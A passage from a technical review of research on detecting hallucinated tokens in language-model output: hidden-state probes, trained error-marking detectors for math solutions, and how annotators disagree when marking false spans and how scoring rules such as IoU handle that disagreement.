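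Even so, the model mishandled 42% of the hallucinations that the probes caught. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search both labelled the training data and judged the final answers, so any mistakes it makes consistently would make the result look better than it is. *UniProbe*, by Samuel, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, tried a more direct repair for models that describe images, in which software rejects a flagged token and has the model choose another.

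### Reading another model's text

A probe can use hidden states from a different model than the one that wrote the text. Any open-weight model can process a finished answer and produce hidden states for its tokens, so a probe can check text from a commercial model whose internals are inaccessible.

Obeso and colleagues trained probes with adapters on five models and tested each one on text from the other four. AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on that text than on the model's own. Probes on larger models did better on text from all five models. On the 224 relabelled answers, which Llama 3.1 8B had written, the 70B model's probe scored 0.933 with the original labels and the 8B model's own probe scored 0.910. Larger models also get larger adapters, which may explain part of the difference.

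Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, asked whether a smaller model could do the same for the exact token where a hallucinated span begins. Their classifiers label each token as outside a hallucination, the first token of one, or a continuation of one. Some of the classifiers also account for which labels can follow each other, since a continuation must come after a first token.

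The experiment used answers that Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, had written from documents in RAGTruth. Only 57 of the 11,914 test tokens began a hallucinated span. AUROC is a poor guide when such tokens are this rare, so the classifiers were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across levels of recall. Random guessing would score 0.005. The best classifier using Mistral's own hidden states scored 0.221, and the best one using those of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 0.242.

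That difference is too small to support the title. At the thresholds Gupta and Buscaldi used, the better classifier for each model found about 12 of the 57 starting points from Mistral's hidden states and about 11 from SmolLM2's. Two of the five classifiers did better with Mistral's own states. Gupta and Buscaldi ran each classifier once and present the result as preliminary. Still, the result makes it unlikely that Mistral's hidden states hold much information about these starting points that a smaller model's hidden states lack.

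Larger experiments on whole answers gave similar results. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, averaged a reading model's hidden states over all the tokens of an answer and trained a linear classifier on 15,090 RAGTruth answers. The reading models were 2024 Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894 on answers written by six language models. Leaving one of those six models' answers out of the training data lowered AUROC by about 0.02.

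The reading model's size made little difference there or in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026), which tested seven reading models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. The best AUROC for each model was between 0.814 and 0.837. The most useful signal was how much attention the reading model gave to the source document. For long factual answers, *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that smaller models' hidden states could be used to detect errors in other models' text.

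The RAGTruth results are less puzzling than those of Obeso and colleagues because the source document is in the prompt. Any competent reader can compare the answer with it, so the internal state of the model that wrote the answer hardly matters. When a model produces a date from memory, the prompt contains no source to compare it with.

### The writer's doubt or general knowledge

When a probe flags a date that a model wrote from memory, it may be detecting that model's uncertainty or using knowledge that any similar model has. If the probe also works on text written by other models, that favors shared knowledge but doesn't rule out uncertainty. Models train on much of the same text and tend to lack information about the same people, so uncertainty in the model reading the text can serve as a proxy for uncertainty in the model that wrote it.

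Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found a way to separate the two. They trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer it correctly, using either that model's hidden states or a different model's. They used three models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters and, in a further test, Qwen3 32B. Over all questions, probes that used the answering model's hidden states had no consistent advantage.

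But on factual questions, any two models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time, so Ashuach and colleagues looked at the questions where only one of the two was right. On trivia, a model's own hidden states now gave an AUROC 0.015 to 0.034 higher than the best alternative. This advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, as expected if it came from the model's attempt to recall the fact. There was no advantage in mathematics.

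A model's hidden states seem to contain a little private information about whether it will get a fact right. These probes had access only to the question. A probe that also has access to the answer has more information, so general knowledge should contribute more to its predictions.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained whole models, instead of probes, to predict whether an answer was right. Qwen 2.5 72B judged Llama 3 70B's exam answers more accurately than Llama did. Qwen also scored higher on the exam, 83.5% against 78.3%, so it could more often produce the right answer itself. When neither model was given the answers, they predicted Llama's success about equally well.

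A model's answers to direct questions about hallucinations don't fully reflect the information in its hidden states. Obeso and colleagues asked the Llama models whether sentences in their own long answers contained a hallucination, and AUROC was 0.58 to 0.68. Rathmayr and colleagues put a similar question to their reading models about other models' answers. AUROC was 0.42 to 0.73, at least 0.17 below the probe's with the same model.

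A probe might also succeed by learning which kinds of words tend to be wrong, without using doubt or factual knowledge. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) tested how much hidden states from Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B improve a classifier that already has the text, the output probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. One task was to name the catalogue number of a security weakness or attack technique, which the models often invented. For Llama, hidden states raised AUROC by only 0.004 on this task and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions.

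The first task left little room for improvement. For Qwen, a classifier given only the catalogue numbers already had an AUROC of 0.98, partly because the same numbers could appear in training and testing. Names and dates in long answers vary far more, so hidden states may add more there. Obeso and colleagues didn't compare their probes with a separate classifier given only the words, so their results don't show how much of the 0.90 depends on hidden states.

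A more serious problem for these probes is that a model can recall something strongly and still be wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama is closely associated with Chicago, and the same association would correctly answer a question about where he lived. Because the model is using this association rather than guessing, there may be no uncertainty for a probe to detect.

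To identify association errors, Cheang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the person or thing in the question and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They counted a wrong answer as an association error if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama 3 8B made 1,406 association errors and 7,381 other errors. Existing detectors separated the other errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.48 to 0.69 for association errors.

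Errors of association made up 1% of the answers about the least-known subjects and 14% of those about the best-known. A detector that works well on obscure subjects could miss many errors about famous ones. Cheang and colleagues used one-line factual prompts and didn't test the probes trained on LongFact++. Those probes learned from long answers that include biographies of notable people and accounts of landmark cases, so they may do better on errors of association.

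## A separate model that marks errors in mathematical solutions

Developers can train a separate model to read finished text and mark the false tokens, instead of adding a probe to an existing language model. This detector needs only the text, so it can read text from any model.

Marking errors with a separate model is easiest when the answer is based on documents. In *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and Recski (2025) trained ModernBERT, an encoder, on the marked answers in RAGTruth. An encoder processes a whole text at once, so its hidden state for each word reflects the words before and after it. The model takes in the documents, question and answer together, and estimates the probability that each answer token is unsupported.

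The larger version has 396 million parameters, which is small for a language model. It scored an F1 of 79.2% at detecting answers that contained a hallucination. Its F1 for overlap with the marked spans was only 58.9%, with a precision of 65% and a recall of 54%. GPT-4 Turbo, prompted but not specially trained, reached a span F1 of 28.3%.

HaluGate, which vLLM (2025) built for live services, has the same design and treats the output of a tool as the source document. If a database returns 1887–1889 as the construction dates of the Eiffel Tower and the model writes "1950", HaluGate should mark the year. vLLM reports an F1 of 59% for the token detector, which misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and a third of its flags are false. Another model then compares each flagged span with the source and drops those that the source supports, which can remove false alarms but can't recover missed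 errors. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) extends the approach to Danish and Icelandic, with a language model writing the errors used for training.

A mathematical solution usually comes with no source document to compare it with. The detector has to judge whether each line is right.

### From quoted errors to token labels

Min and colleagues trained detectors for this task in May 2026 and called them TokenHD. Existing datasets had few solutions in which the incorrect tokens were marked, so the team used language models to mark them. GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, wrote two solutions to each problem. Four models from 2025 served as critics: o4-mini, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each critic had to quote every wrong passage word for word.

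On average, only 64% of the critics' quotations matched the solution exactly. The rest usually differed slightly in how formulas or line breaks looked. Then o4-mini searched for the passage that each failed quotation referred to, in up to three rounds, which raised the share of matches to 98%. Each token got a vote of 1 if it overlapped a matched quotation and 0 otherwise.

Each critic checked the same solution several times, and the average of its votes gave a score between 0 and 1. To combine the critics, Min and colleagues gave each one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1:

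a = Σₖ wₖ āₖ

Here āₖ is critic k's average vote for a token and wₖ is that critic's weight. The result, a, is called a soft label because it can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The weights minimize the mean squared error between the soft labels and reference labels on a small validation set. They are about 0.60 for o4-mini, 0.30 for GPT-4.1 and 0.09 for QwQ-32B, which leaves almost no weight for the DeepSeek model.

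Suppose a solution contains "7 × 8 = 54", and each number and symbol is one token. Three hypothetical critics, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, each check it four times. Critic A quotes the whole equation in two checks and only "= 54" in the other two. Critic B quotes the whole equation in two checks and finds no error in the other two. Critic C never finds an error.

| Token | Critic A (0.6) | Critic B (0.3) | Critic C (0.1) | Weighted label | Plain average |
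|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| × | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| = | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 54 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The label for "54" is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.75. For a yes-or-no label, a token counts as hallucinated if its score is above 0.5. The weighted labels mark "= 54", but the plain average marks nothing because it gives critic C, which missed the error, the same weight as critic A, which found it.

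With the real critics, plain averages matched the reference labels with an F1 of 60.2%, and weighted labels reached 78.2%. Weighted labels from o4-mini and GPT-4.1 alone reached 78.8%, so the two weaker critics added nothing by this measure.

### Training on rare errors

Min and colleagues discarded solutions whose final answer was wrong but in which no critic had found an error. They also discarded solutions in which no token had a label of at least 0.5. This makes the labels cleaner but removes the errors that are hardest to find. They used the remaining solutions, about 49,000, to train four Qwen3 models from 2025, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to output a score ŝ for every token.

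Most tokens are sound, so the loss gives the rare false ones more weight:

loss = −[(1 − q) · a · log ŝ + q · (1 − a) · log(1 − ŝ)]

where q is the share of the solution's tokens with a high label. If 5% of the tokens have one, a token labelled 1 counts 19 times as much as a token labelled 0.

Taken literally, the formula means that the detector learns nothing from a solution without errors. In such a solution, a is 0 for every token and q is also 0, so the loss is zero whatever the detector outputs. The training data did include some correct solutions, so the software may calculate q over many solutions at once.

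### Small detectors, and how little size adds

The test solutions also came from GPT-4o-mini. The table gives F1 on faulty solutions and, for correct solutions, the share of tokens that the detector left unflagged. Math-500 contains 500 competition problems, and AIME-2025 comes from a harder American school competition.

| Model | Math-500, F1 on faulty | Math-500, unflagged in correct | AIME-2025, F1 on faulty | AIME-2025, unflagged in correct |
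|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenHD 0.6B | 63.6% | 94.8% | 64.3% | 89.3% |
| TokenHD 1.7B | 64.4% | 98.1% | 67.0% | 96.4% |
| TokenHD 4B | 64.6% | 98.1% | 67.3% | 92.7% |
| TokenHD 8B | 64.6% | 98.7% | 68.9% | 95.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1% | 99.8% | 56.2% | 99.3% |
| o4-mini | 71.4% | 99.9% | 76.1% | 100% |

Before training, the 0.6B model could look for errors only by answering a prompt that asked for them, and its F1 on Math-500 was 9.9%. After training, it beat QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about 50 times its size, without writing out any analysis.

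The gain from size is much less impressive. On Math-500, the 8B detector is only 0.9 points better than the 0.6B one, although Min and colleagues write that performance scales consistently with size. In a separate check of the thresholds, they report an F1 of 60.7% for the 8B detector on Math-500 at the same default settings. This differs from their other figure for the same detector by about four times the gain from size.

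Larger detectors raise fewer false alarms. In correct Math-500 solutions, the 0.6B detector flags 5.2% of tokens and the 8B detector 1.3%. On AIME-2025, the 0.6B detector flags 10.7%, or about 64 tokens in a correct 600-token solution. This figure must come from very few solutions, because AIME-2025 has only 30 problems and GPT-4o-mini probably solved few of them. QwQ-32B flags almost nothing in correct solutions, so part of the small detectors' advantage on faulty ones may come from flagging more tokens in general.

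The plateau near 64% may occur because the detectors read only from left to right, as Qwen3 models normally do and encoders do not. Such a detector has to score the "7" in "7 × 8 = 54" before it reaches the mistake. If the reference labels cover the whole equation, a detector of any size could only guess that token's label.

The detectors' accuracy also depends on which model wrote the solution. On Gemini 2.0 Flash's solutions to Math-500, the 8B detector's F1 fell to 41.4%. Adding solutions by Gemini to the training data, along with code, raised F1 only to 42.5%. The same addition raised F1 from 49.4% to 73.6% on GPT-4o-mini's code for one benchmark. New training data can therefore help a lot, but something about Gemini's mathematical errors made them harder to mark.

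Marking the errors did little to help GPT-4o-mini fix them. The model corrected 16.9% of its faulty Math-500 solutions within three attempts when told only that the solution was wrong, 19.9% when the text included the 8B detector's marks, and 20.3% when it included the reference labels. Min and colleagues describe the detector as reaching 98% of the upper bound set by the reference labels, but GPT-4o-mini reached 83% of that bound without any marks.

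### Labels from GPT-5 and o3

All these scores measure agreement with two other language models, GPT-5 and o3, both from 2025. The two models marked the errors in the test solutions, and the reference labels came from averaging their votes and applying a threshold of 0.5. Against this reference, GPT-5's labels had an F1 of 86.7% on Math-500 and o3's had 82.0%. Since each model's votes were part of the average, the two models probably agree less with each other than with the reference.

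Such models also produced the reference labels for the validation set. The critics' weights were therefore tuned towards the kind of labels used in the test, and the detectors could learn where GPT-5 and o3 tend to start and end their spans. QwQ-32B and GPT-4.1 did not have this advantage. A critic that quoted a whole sentence where GPT-5 quoted half of it would lose points even if it had found the same mistake.

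The test excludes any wrong solution in which neither GPT-5 nor o3 found an error. Measuring how often such models miss errors therefore requires human labels. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians mark every step of 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems, which took over 500 hours. They asked models to identify the first wrong step or report that there was none. The average of the accuracies on flawed and flawless solutions was 70.6% for GPT-5 and 60.3% for o3.

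Those solutions came from much stronger models than GPT-4o-mini, and most were proofs, where each step also had to be properly justified. GPT-5 and o3 probably do better on Math-500, but the results give reason for caution about using them to label the work of stronger models, whose mistakes Pandit and colleagues found harder to catch.

Min and colleagues asked people to rate a sample of the labels from 1 to 5. The average was 4.63 for mathematics and science, with slightly higher ratings for accuracy than for completeness. However, the raters had help from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they could easily have missed an error that all the models missed. Rating spans that are already marked is also easier than finding errors unaided, and it doesn't show how much people would disagree about where a span should end.

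### When one slip makes every later line wrong

A shop sells 7 boxes of 8 pens and 10 loose pens, at $2 a pen. A solution reads "7 × 8 = 54, 54 + 10 = 64, 64 × 2 = 128", and concludes that the shop takes in $128. The right answer is $132. Only the first equation contains an arithmetic error, but that error makes both the number of pens (64) and the final amount ($128) wrong.

The rubric in Min and colleagues has conflicting rules for such cases. Under one rule, annotators mark both errors when one causes the other. Under a later rule, they prioritize the original mistake and mark a later step only if it adds an independent error. Since the later rules are meant for ambiguous cases, the second should probably take precedence, which would leave only "7 × 8 = 54" marked.

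But the prompt that GPT-5, o3 and the critics received contains neither rule. Its instructions cover every distinct error, including wrong final answers, which is a good reason to mark "$128" as well.

The choice greatly affects the scores. Suppose each equation has five tokens and a detector flags only the first equation. If the reference also marks only that equation, F1 is 100%. If the reference marks all three, precision is still 100%, but recall is one third and F1 falls to 50%. Inconsistent treatment of inherited errors may therefore account for some of the gap between 64% and a perfect score.

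Other researchers disagree on whether a step that follows from an earlier mistake is itself an error. Pandit and colleagues count every such step as wrong, as in a strict competition. Under the grading prompt in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), valid reasoning from an earlier wrong result is not an error. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) avoids the problem by discarding everything after the first wrong step, but this also discards any later independent mistakes.

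It seems better to give inherited errors their own label. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, call a step an "accumulation error" if it is valid in itself but rests on at least one wrong earlier step. Models are bad at spotting these errors directly. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly classified 48.2% of original errors in faulty school-level solutions but only 13.2% of accumulation errors when it was shown the whole solution up to a given step.

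Mukherjee and colleagues then had GPT-4o list the earlier steps that each step relied on, and check the step against those alone. Software used these lists to label any valid step that depended on a wrong one as an accumulation error. This raised the share of errors identified to 44.9% for accumulation errors and 55.1% for original errors. The reference labels again came from a model, o1-preview, though the researchers found problems in only 5 of the 71 error labels they checked by hand.

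Following the links backwards works only if the checker recognizes the original mistake. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, point out that a wrong step can look plausible until its consequences appear. A solution might assume without proof that a triangle has a right angle, and reach an impossible side length ten lines later. A checker that judges each line only by the lines before it may accept the assumption and mark the side length as the error. Wang and colleagues therefore also check whether each step can support the next one, and use any conflict between the two checks to search for an earlier source of the error. A token detector that reads from left to right has the same problem, because it scores the assumption before it reaches the contradiction.

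Even when a mistake is located correctly, the chance of a right answer may have dropped elsewhere in the solution. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) estimated this chance at each token by having a model finish the solution many times from there. In one AIME solution by Qwen3 4B, the chance fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. Neither token was part of the miscalculated number, 443.

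## Where human annotators disagree about which words are false

Language models that label errors can miss the same ones as the detectors trained on their labels. Human annotation avoids this problem, but annotators often mark different words even when they agree on what is wrong.

### Measuring the overlap between two markings

Suppose a bridge opened on 4 May 1986 and a model writes that it opened "on 4 May 1987". One annotator marks "1987", because only the year is wrong. Another marks "on 4 May 1987", because the bridge didn't open on that date. The usual measure of how well two markings match is intersection over union (IoU):

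IoU = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of characters that the two annotators marked. The numerator counts the characters that both marked, and the denominator counts those that at least one marked. "1987" has 4 characters and "on 4 May 1987" has 13, including spaces, so the IoU is 4/13, or 0.31, on a scale from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical markings. The score is low even though the annotators agree completely about the error.

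A disagreement over a few characters lowers IoU more when the spans are short. If one annotator had marked a false passage of 100 characters and the other had marked the same passage plus nine more characters, the IoU would have been 100/109, or 0.92. F1 is higher than IoU when spans partly overlap, and is 0.47 for the two markings of the date, so scores on the two measures are not directly comparable.

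### Mu-SHROOM: the same task in 14 languages

Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 contest in finding hallucinated spans, drew 43 teams. To build its dataset, Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (*SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025) wrote factual questions for each language that a Wikipedia page could answer, and had open-weight models answer them. They then picked one answer to each question, looking for ones that seemed to contain hallucinations. The 38 models were mostly small ones from 2023 and 2024. The English answers came from versions of Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and Pythia 7B.

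At least three people compared each answer with Wikipedia. Their instructions were to mark the fewest characters they would have to edit or delete to make the answer correct. If only the last digit of "1987" were wrong, an annotator following this rule literally would mark just the "7". But annotators were also told to focus on words that carry meaning and to use their own judgement, which left room for different choices.

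The organizers turned the markings into two kinds of label. A character's soft label is the share of annotators who marked it. The hard label is the set of characters that more than half of the annotators marked. If two of three people mark "1987" and the third marks "on 4 May 1987", the hard label is "1987". The soft label is 1 for those four characters and 0.33 for the other nine.

Each kind of label has its own metric. IoU compares the characters a system marks with the hard label. Spearman correlation compares the system's scores with the soft label, and it is 1 if both rank the characters in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. A system can do well on one metric and badly on the other. One team's English entry had a correlation of 0.42 but an IoU of 0.03, so it ranked characters fairly well, but the characters it marked barely overlapped with the hard label. The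 system with the highest IoU in Spanish, 0.53, had a correlation of only 0.01.

The table shows how well the annotators agreed on the test answers, along with the best system's IoU.

| Language | Annotator agreement | Best system's IoU |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Spanish | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Czech | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| German | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Basque | 0.74 | 0.61 |
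| Farsi | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Arabic | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Swedish | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Finnish | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Catalan | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| French | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Italian | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The two columns use different measures, although the organizers call both IoU. To calculate annotator agreement, they pool every character that anyone marked, work out what share of the pool each annotator marked, and average the shares. For the two markings of the bridge's date, this gives (4/13 + 13/13) ÷ 2, or 0.65, while ordinary IoU gives 0.31. The table therefore doesn't show that the best English system outperformed the annotators.

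The agreement measure also penalizes large groups. If 11 of 12 people mark "1987" and one marks "on 4 May 1987", agreement is only 0.37, because the one longer marking enlarges the pool of marked text. Some English answers had as many as 12 annotators, and Spanish and Chinese answers had up to six, while most other languages had three. When Vázquez and colleagues recalculated agreement for these three languages using fewer annotators per answer, it rose, but group size didn't explain all of the disagreement.

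Training may explain some of the rest. The English and Chinese annotators had no briefing, and each marked only about 20 answers. In most other languages, the same three people marked every answer, so they had time to settle into consistent habits. But the Spanish annotators were briefed, and they agreed with each other almost as little as the English annotators did.

Systems also tended to score worse on answers where the annotators disagreed more. The correlation between agreement and IoU on individual answers ranged from 0.16 in Italian to 0.37 in Chinese. Disagreement explains some of the systems' low scores, but probably not most of them.

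### Three people, one black sheep

The organizers' 2026 contest, SHROOM-Visions, was about answers to questions on photographs. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) presents the contest's dataset, SHEEP. It has 18,400 answers from five models, including Gemma 3 27B from 2025 and Qwen3-VL 8B, and 1,600 in which people planted errors. The answers are in English, French, Italian and Chinese, and nearly all have three annotators each. The organizers again asked annotators to mark the least text that would have to change to correct the answer.

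In one French example, the question is what the black sheep is doing. The model answers that the black sheep is grazing, and adds that its lowered head shows it is busy feeding on the green lawn around it. All three annotators classified the error as something that isn't in the image, but they marked very different amounts of text:

- One marked four separate phrases, including "black sheep" and "grazing on the grass", for a total of 90 characters.
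- Another marked two longer stretches, totalling 111 characters.
- The third marked the entire answer, which has 168 characters.

The intersection over union (IoU) for the three pairs of annotators is 0.58, 0.54 and 0.66. If the photograph contains no black sheep, all three markings are defensible. In that case, changing one detail can't make the answer true, as with Gleditsch's prize.

The average IoU between two annotators was 0.35 for English answers written by models, 0.39 for French, and 0.43 for both Italian and Chinese. These figures use ordinary pairwise IoU, so they can't be compared with the agreement figures from Mu-SHROOM.

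Annotators also disagree about whether an answer contains any error at all. Mickus and colleagues measured this agreement on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from coin flips and 1 is perfect. It was 0.41 for randomly chosen model answers, 0.46 for answers that a model had preselected as likely to contain certain errors, and 0.57 for the answers written by people. A score of 0.41 means that two annotators gave the same verdict about 70% of the time.

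Some guidelines required difficult judgements. If a model said that a man in a photograph was a teacher, annotators had to mark "teacher" unless the image made his job very clear, for example by showing him in front of a class. Reasonable people can disagree about how clear an image is. Some annotators also marked nothing in answers where a writer had planted an error. Some of these errors may have been too subtle, and the annotators may have overlooked others, so disagreement doesn't always mean the text is ambiguous.

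For IoU, *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted a character as hallucinated if at least one annotator had marked it, whereas Mu-SHROOM had required a majority. In the black sheep example, the annotator who marked everything therefore determines the whole reference. A system that marked exactly the 74 characters on which all three annotators agreed would score 74/168, or 0.44, compared with 0.58 under the majority rule.

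The best systems from the 27 teams averaged an IoU of 0.51 and a correlation of 0.58 across the four languages. The ranking was unstable. In English, the winner on a metric that also required systems to identify the right type of error could have finished anywhere from first to tenth on a different sample of similar answers.

Annotators marked no errors in 15.5% to 25.5% of the test answers, depending on the language. A system got full credit on these answers if it marked nothing and no credit if it marked even one word, so boundaries did not affect this part of the score.

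### A system that matches the labels better than people do

Huang, He and colleagues (2025), from the University of California, Santa Cruz (UCSC), finished in the top two in 11 of Mu-SHROOM's 14 languages. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* describes their system, which searches the web for relevant information, uses a language model to identify false content, and then finds the matching words in the answer.

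The team members also marked the 50 English validation answers themselves. Their individual IoU scores against the official hard labels ranged from 0.37 to 0.48, with an average of 0.43. Their best system, based on the 2024 model GPT-4o, scored 0.57 on the same answers. Huang and colleagues conclude that a simple prompting approach with good context can detect hallucinations with "better-than-human accuracy".

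This conclusion is much stronger than the evidence. The experiment shows that the system's markings looked more like the official ones, which could happen even if it found no additional errors. Suppose the hard label for the bridge answer is "1987". A system that marks "1987" scores 1, and a person who marks "4 May 1987" scores 0.4, although both have found the mistake.

A low IoU can be misleading, as one of the team's own systems shows. The system checked facts against a network of people, things and relations built from the search results, and then had a model find the words that expressed each false fact. Its IoU on the validation answers was only 0.22 to 0.23. Huang and colleagues inspected its output and found that it identified false facts reasonably well but was extremely unreliable at locating the corresponding words. The team members' scores may be low for a similar reason. The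 system's IoU also contradicts the paper's statement that all of its systems did better than its best annotator.

The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the human annotators either. Huang and colleagues suggest that their annotators scored low because they didn't have the exact reference pages and may have followed different guidelines. The best system used a prompt that software had tuned to match the official labels, so it could reproduce the official annotators' habits. But tuning can explain only a small part of the gap, because GPT-4o-mini reached 0.55 with search results and an untuned prompt.

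A majority label is also hard for an individual to match, because it leaves out each official annotator's unusual choices, while all of a new annotator's count as errors. A better test would score each official annotator against the majority of the others. If the official annotators also scored about 0.43, the system's 0.57 would mostly show that it is good at predicting a typical marking. The organizers have published the individual markings, so anyone could run this test.

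Until someone does, it is hard to know how much the scores could improve. A detector with an IoU of 0.6 might be missing many errors, or finding nearly all of them but marking their boundaries differently.

### Checking someone else's markings

Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) report much higher agreement, with an average IoU of 0.83, for *HalluTruthQA-4K*. This dataset has 4,000 Arabic questions on Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography, with answers from Fanar-1-9B, a 2025 model. One expert in each field marked the errors, and two research assistants then reviewed the markings.

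The assistants could see the experts' spans, so they only had to decide whether each one was acceptable. If they accepted three quarters of the spans unchanged, and their markings for the rest differed from the expert's as much as "1987" differs from "on 4 May 1987", the average IoU would still be 0.83. If the assistants had started from unmarked text, they might have chosen different boundaries for many of the spans they accepted.

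Several other features of the project probably helped too. Every question had a verified reference answer, and the faulty answers were short, averaging 36 words. The guidelines called for spans that were "minimal but complete", meaning long enough to identify the error but without unrelated correct text. They also covered some difficult cases. Experts were to mark only the supporting evidence if it was wrong but the main answer was right, and to mark the whole answer if all of it was irrelevant or made no sense.

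The experts and assistants agreed even more closely on whether an answer contained an error at all. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.92. Since 45% of the answers had errors, this means they gave the same verdict on about 96% of them. RAGTruth's annotators also agreed more on whole answers than on spans. But SHEEP's annotators often disagreed even about whole answers, so agreement at this level depends on the material and on what the annotators can check it against.

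### Chemistry or 1903?

Better guidelines can settle whether to include "on" or "4 May". They are less help with a sentence like this one:

"Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903."

The sentence "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903" is false because she won a share of the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911. Changing either "Chemistry" to "Physics" or "1903" to "1911" would make it true. The error is in the pairing of field and year, so neither word is false by itself.

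Two annotators who both know these facts could still mark different words, giving an IoU of 0. Marking both words would show where the conflict is, but changing both would produce another false sentence, about the physics prize in 1911.

The user's question sometimes determines which word is false. In "Curie won the chemistry prize in 1903," the year is wrong if the user asked when she won the chemistry prize, and the field is wrong if the user asked which prize she won in 1903. If a model writes the sentence in a biography without such a question, annotators have no reason to prefer one correction over the other.

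Another way to choose is to mark the word at which the sentence becomes false. In "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903", that word is "1903", because the sentence is true up to "Chemistry". But if the model had written "In 1903, Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry", the same rule would select "Chemistry". The rule is useful for a live warning, but it doesn't show which fact the model got wrong.

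### What each remedy gives up

The scoring rule determines which marking ranks highest. Suppose two of three annotators mark "1903" and the third marks "Chemistry". The table shows the IoU for three possible system outputs.

| Reference | System marks "1903" | System marks "Chemistry" | System marks both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of annotators (Mu-SHROOM) | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Any annotator (SHROOM-Visions) | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1 |
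| Best match to one annotator | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |

Under the majority rule, a system gets no credit for marking a reasonable alternative. If four annotators split evenly between two words, neither word has a majority, so the hard label is empty and a system scores best by marking nothing. Counting every marked character instead rewards marking both words. It also scores "Chemistry" above "1903" because the word is longer.

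Soft labels keep the minority view, in this example by giving "1903" a value of 0.67 and "Chemistry" 0.33. Huang and colleagues imitated this by treating five systems as annotators and scoring each character by the share of systems that marked it. On the English test, this raised the correlation to 0.65, from 0.55 for the best single system. But soft labels don't show whether a value of 0.33 reflects a valid alternative or one person's mistake, or that either word could be wrong but not both.

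The best-match rule comes from Huang and colleagues, who call it MaxIoU. It compares a system's marking with each annotator's separately and keeps the highest score, which suits the Curie sentence well. But one careless annotator can make a bad marking score well. In the black sheep example, a system that highlighted the whole answer would get a perfect score. Adding annotators can only raise a system's score, so results from datasets with different numbers of annotators aren't comparable.

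Another remedy is to define the error as the smallest edit that corrects the text. In one version of Huang and colleagues' system, OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, corrects the answer with as few changes as possible, and software marks every word that o1 deleted or replaced. This version scored 0.53 on the English test, slightly below the 0.56 for asking GPT-4o-mini to quote the false text directly.

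Choosing the smallest edit is a clear rule, but it can produce arbitrary results. For the Curie sentence, counting characters favors changing the year because "03" is shorter than "Chemistry", even though the year is no more wrong. The method also can't mark a missing word. The smallest correction to "She won it in 1927" might be "She never won it", in which case software would mark the deleted words "in 1927" and leave "won" unmarked.

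Scoring whole entities, as Obeso and colleagues do with their probes, removes most disagreements about boundaries. Both annotators of the bridge answer would have flagged the same date. But the score no longer shows which part of the date is wrong, and it misses errors in ordinary words, such as "opposed" in a sentence about who opposed a war. It also doesn't settle the Curie case, because "Chemistry" and "1903" are separate entities. For errors like this, it would be better to label the claim as false and record each correction that would make it true, so that a detector is scored as correct if it flags either entity. This would take annotators longer, and they would still have to agree on which corrections to accept.

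## Finding the output token at which a wrong answer is chosen

Annotators mark false words in a finished answer, but the model may have settled on the wrong answer at an earlier word. In "She won it in 1927", for example, the false word may be "1927", but the model may have settled on the wrong answer when it wrote "won". To find that earlier word, researchers have to examine what else the model could have written at each position.

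### The commitment step

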